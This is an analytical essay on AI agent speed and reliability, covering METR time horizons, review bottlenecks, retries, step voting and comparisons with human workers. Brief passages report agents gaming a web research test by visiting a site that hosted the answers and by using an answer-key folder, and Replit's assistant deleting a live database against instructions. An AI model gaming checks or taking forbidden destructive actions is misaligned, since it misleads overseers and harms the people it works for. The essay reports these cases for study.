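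Current agents show some evidence of a similar pattern. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's finding that agents often solve simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fall behind as tasks get harder and budgets grow. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model in the shortest time. People needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at METR's assumed wage, for each 1% improvement. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. People would be expected to achieve about 4% with that budget. However, the test compares cost rather than time, and Astra is newer than any of the models METR named.

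The figures that developers published in late 2026 don't fit a simple trade-off between speed and quality. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's newer model, Astra, scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These times are OpenAI's own estimates, and the figures come from simulations of the delays.

Astra seems to save much of its time by writing less. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On software engineering tests, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol and a fifth as many as Claude Opus 5. On general intelligence tests, it used only about 10% fewer than Sol. These figures don't measure tokens per second, so Astra could write each token more slowly than Sol and still finish first.

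A better model can therefore be faster if it avoids work that a weaker model has to do. The tradeoff between speed and quality is easier to see when the same model runs at different reasoning settings, though even then it can be small. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with no reasoning effort and 99.9% with high effort. These scores are for whole games and can't be converted into per-step success rates. A difference of three percentage points per step would matter a great deal in a task made of many dependent steps.

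### Limits on time and tokens

An agent that works four times as fast as a person can do eight hours of human work in two hours. If its runs stop after two hours, it will fail every task that takes a person more than eight hours, however accurate it is, so its success rate would drop suddenly at that length. In practice an agent's speed varies from task to task, so the drop would be more gradual and could look like the curves that other causes produce.

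Generating more tokens per second can help an agent meet a deadline, but it doesn't help the agent do more work within a token limit. A model that writes twice as fast reaches the same token limit in half the time, with the same amount of work done. To get further, the agent has to use fewer tokens for each piece of work. Taking fewer actions usually helps under both kinds of limit.

### Waiting for tests, experiments and people

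Other delays remain even when the agent has unlimited time and tokens. Suppose a repair takes ten hours. The agent spends six of them reading, reasoning and writing code, and four waiting for builds, tests and a colleague's reply. If the agent becomes ten times as fast, the six hours shrink to 36 minutes and the whole repair takes 4.6 hours. In general, if a is the time that can shrink, b is the time that can't and s is the increase in speed, the total is

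T = a/s + b

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program finishes when only part of it is sped up. In this example, no increase in speed brings the repair below four hours.

| Increase in the agent's speed | Time for its own work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 h | 4 h | 10 h |
| 2 times | 3 h | 4 h | 7 h |
| 10 times | 0.6 h | 4 h | 4.6 h |
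| 100 times | 0.06 h | 4 h | 4.06 h |

Once the agent is ten times as fast, waiting takes up 87% of the total time. Another tenfold increase in speed would save only about half an hour, whereas halving the wait would save two hours.

Better per-step reliability can reduce waiting as well as make a task more likely to succeed. In the payment program, a model that writes faster still waits five hours if it needs all thirty test runs. A model that makes fewer mistakes might need only six runs and wait one hour.

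When people and AI work together, the time people spend is often the part that shrinks least. METR (2026) notes that a time horizon can't simply be converted into a gain in research speed. To estimate that gain, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output and writing code by hand, which requires screen recordings or detailed logs.

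METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of one such gain. People randomly assigned to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure compares two models on a single task, not AI with unaided work. It also counts active human working time, so it doesn't show how much sooner the result was ready in elapsed time.

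### Training on slow tasks

Slow tasks may be a problem during training, before anyone uses the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes behaviour that led to success more likely. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that this is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. These two difficulties are separate, since a drug trial may have a clear result that takes years to arrive.

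Suppose training requires 100 rounds, each of which uses what the model learned in the previous one. The attempts would take about 17 hours in total if each lasted ten minutes, and 300 days if each lasted three days. Thousands of copies of the model can make attempts at the same time within a round, but none can start round 51 until round 50 has ended.

The delay would be smaller if developers could score attempts partway through, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. An agent might also need less than three days for a task that takes a person three days. But a faster model saves little time when most of the task is waiting for an experiment that can't be sped up. Slow training could then leave the model unreliable or without a necessary skill, and its later failures wouldn't reveal that lack of time was the original cause.

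### A company that doubled its output

At one software company, reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after the company's chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the main program.

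The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effects of stable differences between developers and of changes that affected everyone. It can't rule out that developers changed their working habits for other reasons at the same time as they adopted AI.

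Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 46% increase to AI at the level of use reached by the end of the period. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up with use. The exact size is uncertain, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, one of them not statistically significant.

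Since the number of active developers had also grown, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for their size. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the extra time was not due to more rework.

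The company reached its target by reducing human review. It could hardly have reached it if review had been as fixed as the four hours of waiting in the earlier example. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

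The company had therefore eased a limit on speed by accepting less human checking, which could let more errors through. He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that were later reversed did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These crude measures miss undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI tools, with no cap on spending and many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

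Other companies disagree about how much review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want a human to remain accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that humans must not review code. Many developers take a middle position, using AI to draft review comments, explain changes and decide which ones deserve attention. According to the paper, a heavy review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

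### From code to released software

Writing and reviewing code are only two stages in producing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing and managing code, through several later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might already be using AI privately.

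In a study of three kinds of coding tool, autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of related changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages.

| Measure of output | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (1 = before) |
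|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25. That number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not very easily. If the two count equally and X is AI output and H is human effort, production at a given stage is

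Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

With the human part H fixed at 1, raising AI output X from 1 to 2 increases Y by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would increase Y by only 26%. The equal weights are a simplification, but for any weights the human part limits how much Y can increase.

Waiting may not explain all of the decline from code to releases. AI tools may write longer code for the same feature, so a 17-fold rise in lines probably represents much less than a 17-fold rise in useful work. A single release can also contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from the pattern of output, whereas He and colleagues measured delays in review directly. Their study of one company shows that such a bottleneck can slow work, but we can't tell from the GitHub data how much of the gap between commits and releases it explains.

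Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps grew sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more slowly in the Google Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, but the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't need to attract customers.

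AI development itself may have less restrictive bottlenecks. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account of METR's findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mainly because AI is doing some of the research. He adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The twofold gain alone doesn't show that bottlenecks are absent, since unlimited speed would make even the ten-hour repair 2.5 times as fast. Outsiders also can't examine the argument that they are absent. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

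## Retries, votes and checks as ways to turn speed into reliability

An agent that works much faster than a person can make up for some failures by trying again. If it finishes an attempt in an hour and the person needs a day, it can discard several bad results and still finish first. How much retrying helps depends on whether anyone can tell that a result is bad, and on whether a second attempt has a real chance of succeeding where the first one failed.

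### The price of a correct result

A checker is a test, person or program that tells a correct result from a wrong one. With a perfect checker, an agent can simply repeat a task until the result passes. If each attempt takes a hours and succeeds with probability s, regardless of earlier attempts, the agent needs 1/s attempts on average, and the expected time is

T = a/s

If each attempt takes one hour and succeeds 50% of the time, the agent needs two hours on average for a task that takes a person eight. With a 5% success rate it needs twenty hours on average, so the person is usually faster. The agent's average time is the length of an attempt divided by the success rate, so it matches the person's eight hours at a success rate of 12.5%. Doubling the agent's speed saves as much time as doubling its success rate, because either one halves the average time.

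Results vary widely around the average. An agent with a 12.5% success rate has a 34% chance of failing all eight attempts that fit into the person's eight hours. Running copies at the same time shortens the wait. Twenty copies with a 5% success rate have a 64% chance of producing at least one correct result within the hour, but they use twenty hours of computation, and someone must check all twenty results.

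If each check takes c hours, the expected time rises to (a + c)/s. The table shows the effect when a person needs half an hour to check each one-hour attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts | Time without checking | Time with checking | Person's share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 h | 3 h | 1 h |
| 20% | 5 | 5 h | 7.5 h | 2.5 h |
| 12.5% | 8 | 8 h | 12 h | 4 h |
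| 5% | 20 | 20 h | 30 h | 10 h |

At 5%, the person would spend longer checking than doing the eight-hour task herself. Retries also add to the backlog of a team whose reviewers already can't keep up with AI-written code. In the payment program, the only sure test of a repair may be to wait and see whether the double charges return at midnight. Each check then takes up to a day, so a faster agent saves almost no time.

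Few checkers are perfect. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also lets through one wrong result in ten. If the agent succeeds half the time, about 9% of the results that pass are wrong. If it succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of them are wrong, because the agent produces nineteen wrong results for every correct one. Retries with a weak agent therefore need a much stricter checker than retries with a good agent.

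An agent may also pass a check without doing the work. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public comparison of agents, reports many cases in which an agent taking a web research test went straight to a site that hosted the answers. It also reports that the agents had access to a folder containing the answer key. Someone who retries until a result passes will accept such runs along with those in which the agent did the work.

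### When another attempt does not help

The formula a/s assumes that an agent has the same chance of success on every task and every attempt. But in METR's tests on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, its average is still 50%, but three attempts per task raise that only to 62.5%, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent 50% chance. More attempts can't raise it above about 67%.

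Without a limit on attempts, the agent would work forever on the third of tasks it can't do. The best limit depends on how much a failure reveals about the task. After one failure, there is a two in three chance that the task is one the agent can't do, so the next attempt has a 17% chance of success. After two failures, that falls to 10%. If each attempt takes one hour and a person can always do the job in eight, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 12.5%. The agent should therefore try twice and then hand over the task. This takes about 4 hours 50 minutes on average, which is less than the person's eight hours but more than twice the two hours that the simple formula predicts.

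Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. The table gives both for an agent with an average success rate of 50%, first if it has a 50% chance on every task and then if its chance differs between three equal groups of tasks.

| Attempts | At least one succeeds, coin tosses | At least one succeeds, thirds | All succeed, coin tosses | All succeed, thirds |
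|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 3% | 34% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 67% | 0.1% | 33% |

When tasks vary in difficulty, retries are less useful but the agent is more dependable. A company that has learned which tasks belong to the first third can delegate them without checking each one. It couldn't do this if the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task.

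Pass@k is the right measure if a good checker exists and a failed attempt does no harm, as when a mathematician searches for a proof. Pass^k suits an agent that issues refunds all day, because each customer gets only one attempt. Some failures also make a second attempt pointless. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

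### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require browsing, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They excluded the other 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because they contained errors. Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked agents how confident they were in their results.

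The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. The overall reliability score also includes how well an agent copes with faults and new wording, how well it predicts its own success, and whether it takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of resources from run to run.

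Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy rose a great deal. Princeton's tracker, which includes models released since the study's first version, shows the same pattern. On τ-bench, the newer models made small gains. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

This conclusion matters somewhat less to someone who only wants correct results. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome, and the least accurate of the 15 agents, with a success rate of 17%, has the fifth-highest score. When such an agent starts to succeed on some attempts at tasks it always failed before, its score falls. Taking the same actions each time matters to an auditor, but not to someone who can test the finished program. The researchers chose measures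 that don't rise automatically with accuracy, so agents could be failing much less often even if their scores on these measures have improved slowly.

The first figures also made agents look less consistent than they were. *New Paper*, a summary of the original results by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 30% to 75% for consistency of outcome. An error in the formula had scored every task as zero unless all its runs had the same result, so a task with four successes in five runs scored no better than one with three. With a corrected formula, repaired test software and newer models, the tracker now gives a range of 55% to 87%.

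The corrected scores can be used to estimate how often a retry would succeed after a failed first attempt. On a task with success rate p, the chance that one attempt fails and the next succeeds is p(1 − p). For an agent with a consistency score of C from five runs, this chance averages about 5(1 − C)/16 across tasks. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeded in 80% of its runs and had a score of 0.85, which gives 4.7%. Since 20% of its first attempts fail, a second attempt would succeed after about 23% of those failures. If attempts were independent, the figure would be 80%. For the next two most accurate agents, the estimates are 28% and 19%.

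Like METR's thirds, these estimates suggest that most failures recur. They may be somewhat too low for an agent set up to retry, because the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow it. More varied attempts might rescue more tasks. Rewording the instructions is one way to vary them, and it affected the results of many models.

A fast agent might also check its own work, but its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The tracker reports how often an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%, the highest-scoring agent reached 75%, and the most accurate agent reached only 54%. Recent models are better than earlier ones at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they are not noticeably better at telling which of their results are right.

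### Voting on every step

Where no checker exists, a program can ask a model for the same step several times and take the most common answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two are, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is an error rate of 0.03%, about a thirtieth of the original. For a task of 1,000 steps, it raises the chance of success from 0.004% to about 74%. Five answers per step would raise it to 99%. Different copies of the model can produce the answers for each step at the same time, so using three answers triples the work but hardly changes the wall-clock time.

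Voting among three whole attempts would be useless. Each attempt at the 1,000 steps has a 0.004% chance of being right, so all three would almost certainly be wrong. Voting has to happen while a correct answer is still the most likely one.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an extreme case, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, whose shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in a thousand moves, a model working alone would make about a thousand errors, and the first would typically come within the first thousand moves.

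Each move had its own call to the model, which contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move of another disk. The model returned the move and the new position, which became the input to the next call. No call contained the history of the game, so earlier mistakes in the text could not make new ones more likely.

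For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance that it wins with a required lead of k is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With a 1% error rate and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs only slightly more votes per step.

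The program also discarded suspicious answers before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its answer tends to be long and badly formatted. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. The program discarded badly formatted answers and asked the model again instead of repairing them.

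The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Some of the larger models made fewer errors per step, but using the small model saved thousands of dollars because each call cost so much less. Cognizant (2025), the company behind the research, also reports that small models gave the most reliability for the money. With a lead of three, each move needed at least three calls, or more than 3.1 million in total, and nearly all the expense came from these first three rounds.

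Assigning more moves to each call would have cost far more. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with a 1% error rate per step, assigning 100 moves to each call roughly doubles the cost of a million-step task. Assigning 1,000 multiplies the cost by more than 10,000, because two answers of that length almost never agree on every move.

If the votes for each move took three seconds to arrive, a million dependent moves would take 36 days, however many copies voted.

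Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. Some answers came from reading a list of disks from the wrong end, which made disk 14 appear to be at the top of a peg instead of disk 2. Two versions of this mistake led to the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers. The correct answer eventually won, unlike on some steps of Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzles, where most answers contained the same mistake.

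This experiment relied heavily on a known procedure. The procedure divided the task into steps before the model started and gave every step exactly one right answer, so the program could compare answers by checking whether they matched. It also meant that each call needed only a short description of the current position. Debugging the payment program has none of these properties. Two engineers may choose different next steps that are both sensible, and nobody can list the steps in advance.

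Meyerson and colleagues say they tested execution, not the ability to find a strategy. In a smaller experiment, they had the model split multiplication problems into simpler parts itself, with votes on both the split and the answers. It solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of the six-digit ones with enough votes. This experiment removed the advantage of being given a strategy, but multiplication still has a single right answer.

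### Very large tasks that are easy to check

A checker is more useful if it can test parts of a task and not just the whole. Suppose a program has 20 parts, and an agent gets each right 90% of the time. If the agent can test only the finished program, it succeeds 12% of the time and needs 8.2 complete attempts on average, which means writing 164 parts. If it can test each part as soon as it is written and redo only the faulty ones, it writes about 22 parts on average.

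In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that this is why agents can now do some enormous software engineering (SWE) tasks. An agent first writes a large set of tests, then spends a very long time improving its program against them. It still makes poor decisions, but the tests expose many of them, so the agent can correct them. Several copies of the model can write tests independently, which makes it less likely that a gap in one set ruins the result.

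Greenblatt tried this on two software projects that he estimates would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. He spent one or two hours writing instructions, then left the agents to work almost entirely on their own. He estimates that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work on the projects. One program came close to a commercial product or beat it in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality, and he had to remind the agents to continue, to clean up and to work on what mattered most.

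He estimates that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years as of March 2026, if the agent may spend about as much on tokens and experiments as a person would cost. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be four times. His evidence is thin for such a large claim, because he doesn't name the two projects and the estimates of how long people would need are his own. He does cite other cases, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

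These results show much less about reliability than about the size of tasks. Greenblatt expects the horizon at 50% success to be years or decades at the end of 2026, but the horizon at 90% success to be only hours or days. He adds that the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than random failures on a given one. If so, an agent with a good checker and unlimited retries still can't do some fairly small tasks.

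Greenblatt finds that agents struggle most with tasks that require good ideas or a view of how the whole system fits together. On a machine-learning problem that others had already optimised heavily, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They chose ideas badly, mostly tried small adjustments, and spent much of their time waiting for experiments. Greenblatt also says that software in which several processes run at once is hard to build by trial and error. Tests can easily miss a rare fault in such software. If two processes in the payment program collide in one run out of a thousand, a faulty repair passes 100 test runs in a row 90% of the time.

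Good tests can help agents while they work, and developers also use them to train models. Greenblatt thinks the first benefit is larger. He expects a wide gap between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only developers can check during training, and a smaller gap between this second group and tasks that nobody can check easily. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* instead attributes the long horizons to how easy these tasks are to split up, so that a huge team of people who each knew little about the project could also do them. The two explanations are hard to separate in software, because a program made of parts that can be tested separately is also easy to divide.

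### Whether more computation is enough

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think of an agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, but only by triple-checking everything, at a speed and price that no customer would accept. He said it would be very convincing, since he did not expect high costs to last. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation could make agents reliable without new ideas. He also thought that how much harm errors do explained much of where agents worked well. A research assistant that writes a poor report wastes some reading time, while a shopping agent may buy the wrong thing.

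Meyerson and colleagues soon showed that repetition and voting can make a weak model extremely reliable without changing the model itself. Their method needed some engineering, but voting is an old technique. Narayanan's doubt was therefore too strong for tasks with a known procedure. The experiment has little bearing on planning a wedding, where no procedure determines a single correct next step.

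In Greenblatt's projects, which are closer to open-ended work, extra computation made larger tasks possible, but the quality was uneven. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on month-long tasks and 90% of the time on tasks that take days is very useful, but it is not the dependable agent that Cotra described.

The Princeton measurements can't settle the question, because Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent one standard set-up and did not let it vote or retry. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are also older than GPT-6 Astra. They did find that models that reason before answering, and so use more computation, were generally more reliable than those that don't, although reliability improved less than accuracy. In *New Paper*, they leave open whether general methods such as more computation will be enough, or whether each weakness will need separate work.

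They expect high-stakes unsupervised work to require success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the last. With step voting, if errors are independent and the error rate is 1%, each tenfold cut adds only about half a vote to the required lead. But if most answers share the same mistake, voting can't achieve even the first cut.

For shopping and weddings, Narayanan's doubt still looks right. An agent could repeat its search and compare the results before it pays, so a second attempt need not involve irreversible actions. But it would have to recognise which result was good, and the most accurate agent on the Princeton tracker could hardly tell its successes from its failures. The same model, asked again, would often repeat its first mistake. Triple-checking would help most where the agent can compare its plan with an outside source, such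 as the price on the order form or a guest list the couple has already approved.

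## Whether a model can be treated as a sped-up human

Treating a model as a sped-up human works fairly well for some software work, but current models also differ from people in ways that no change of speed could produce. An agent that takes an hour to do a person's eight-hour day of work looks like a person working eight times as fast. If it were equivalent to one, the length of a task and the agent's speed would be enough to predict when the work would be finished and how good it would be.

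### The claim and its origins

The sped-up-human view holds that a model can do the tasks a person can do, succeeds and fails at them in the same pattern, and needs less time. Suppose H(t) is the quality of the result a person reaches after t hours on a task. A model that worked exactly like that person, only s times as fast, would reach

A(t) = H(s × t)

If a model were equivalent to a person sped up by a factor of s = 8, its result after one hour would equal the person's after eight. The same s would have to apply to every task and any number of hours.

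Nick Bostrom's speed superintelligence, from *Superintelligence* (2014), fits this description. His simplest example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. He wrote that a simulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The equation would apply to such a system almost by definition, because it would be a copy of a person. Developers train language models on human-written text, which gives much less reason to expect them to share human strengths and weaknesses.

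In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo defines a t-AGI as a system that, on most cognitive tasks, beats most human experts who are given time t. This definition does not depend on how the system works. METR's time horizon also uses a scale of human time, but it is based on a fixed success rate rather than a comparison with experts, and it covers mainly software tasks.

Forecasters use the horizon to estimate when AI systems could take over people's jobs. Witkin cites the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable systems. He adds that many people who share the chart online imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR extrapolated its 2025 trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. To conclude from that horizon that a system could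 replace a worker, a forecaster has to assume that the system would do whatever the worker would have done in that month.

### How METR measured the human side

METR's human times come from skilled professionals, but METR acknowledges in a note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The tasks were also low-context, meaning that they stood alone and required no prior knowledge of a program. Such tasks suit an agent, which starts each run without that knowledge, better than they suit an employee who has worked on the same program for years.

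METR times only successful attempts, which matters more for the view of a model as a sped-up human than for METR's trend. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in 6 and 10 hours, and three give up. METR would list the task at about 7 hours 45 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times, but someone hired at random from the five would have only a 40% chance of finishing it. On another task, a different two might succeed. The listed lengths therefore describe someone able to do every task, which no single participant was.

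METR considers its human success rates a weak baseline because many failures had irrelevant causes and participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. METR's later *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, however, adjusted some task lengths for human failures. People had succeeded at 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, so METR divided their times by 0.72. Dividing by the human success rate in the example would lengthen that task from 7 hours 45 minutes to more than 19 hours.

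Smaller choices, such as how to average the successful times, also affect the result. An arithmetic mean would have made the estimated task lengths about 25% longer than the geometric mean does. METR estimates in its note that different conventions could change a horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. A change of that size hardly affects a trend in which horizons grow many times over, but it does affect a claim that a particular model has reached human level.

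### Comparing models with people at every length

People also succeed less often at METR's longer tasks, so a fixed success rate does not match human performance at every task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore fits a logistic curve to the results of METR's human participants and defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's curve crosses theirs. The model is more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than this and less reliable on longer ones.

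The human success rate falls to 50% on tasks of 98 minutes, to 22% at 16 hours and, if the curve continued beyond the data, to about 3% at one month. A sped-up copy of METR's average participant would therefore have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, however fast it worked. GPT-5's 50% horizon was already longer, at 137 minutes. Its curve crossed the human one at about 4.5 hours, where both would succeed about 36% of the time.

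On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The argument is that being years from 80% success on month-long tasks is a poor reason to say AI is years from human level, since nobody has shown that people reach 80% on them. A task can be long because it has many easy parts, which a patient person can complete reliably, or because it is hard, like proving a difficult theorem. METR's existing tasks don't determine which kind an extrapolated one-month task would be.

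The weakness of the measure became clear with Claude Opus 4.5. If α is the height of a logistic curve at one minute and β is its slope, the model's curve (m) and the human curve (h) cross at the length t for which

log₂(t) = (α_m − α_h)/(β_m − β_h)

The slope was 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for people. Dividing by such a small difference gave a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against taking this number literally. If the model's slope had been 0.42, with the same 50% horizon, the result would have been about 16 years.

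A stronger human baseline changes the answer even more. The post also considers people who succeed at 50% of the 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, but have the same success rate on one-minute tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon against them is 36 minutes. The table gives the success rates implied by the published slopes and horizons.

| Task length | METR's participants | Hypothetical stronger people | Claude Opus 4.5 |
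|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 73% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 62% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 50% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 beats METR's participants at every length in the table, but it falls behind the stronger group at some length under one hour. Nobody has measured the stronger group, and there is no particular reason to use 50% for it. Better-motivated people might do much better still on the longest tasks.

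*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the date of human-level performance is less sensitive than the horizon. It used a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, assuming that the slopes of models were approaching the human slope. The projected dates were September 2026 for METR's participants, December 2026 for people with 50% success at 16 hours, and April 2027 for people with 80%. A commenter objected that the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which reflects the slope, had shown no consistent trend before Opus 4.5. METR later found that a single slope shared by all models predicts best, which supports the objection. If models share a slope, it isn't converging on the human one, and the forecast of a sudden jump to human level loses its main support.

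The post is right that a 50% or 80% horizon can't by itself show how a model compares with a person. The measure it proposes instead requires accurate human success rates on long tasks, which are the weakest part of METR's data. Even if a model and people had the same success rate at every task length, they could still fail on different tasks.

### What more time buys

Giving people and agents the same problems and varying the time avoids some of these difficulties. METR's first such test was *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a set of seven machine-learning research problems on which 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour scores come from several separate attempts,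 so they don't show how either side would do with 32 hours of continuous work.

No value of s in the equation fits this. A person's best result so far can't get worse with more time, so if the agents had been like people working faster, by any factor, they would have been ahead at every time budget. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and one wrote code for graphics chips that ran faster than any expert's, but the agents then gained much less from additional hours.

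The models in that test date from 2024, and later ones do better. Opus 4.6, for instance, always succeeded on one of the seven problems, training a small chat model. The lead that people had at eight hours in 2024 therefore does not show how today's models would do.

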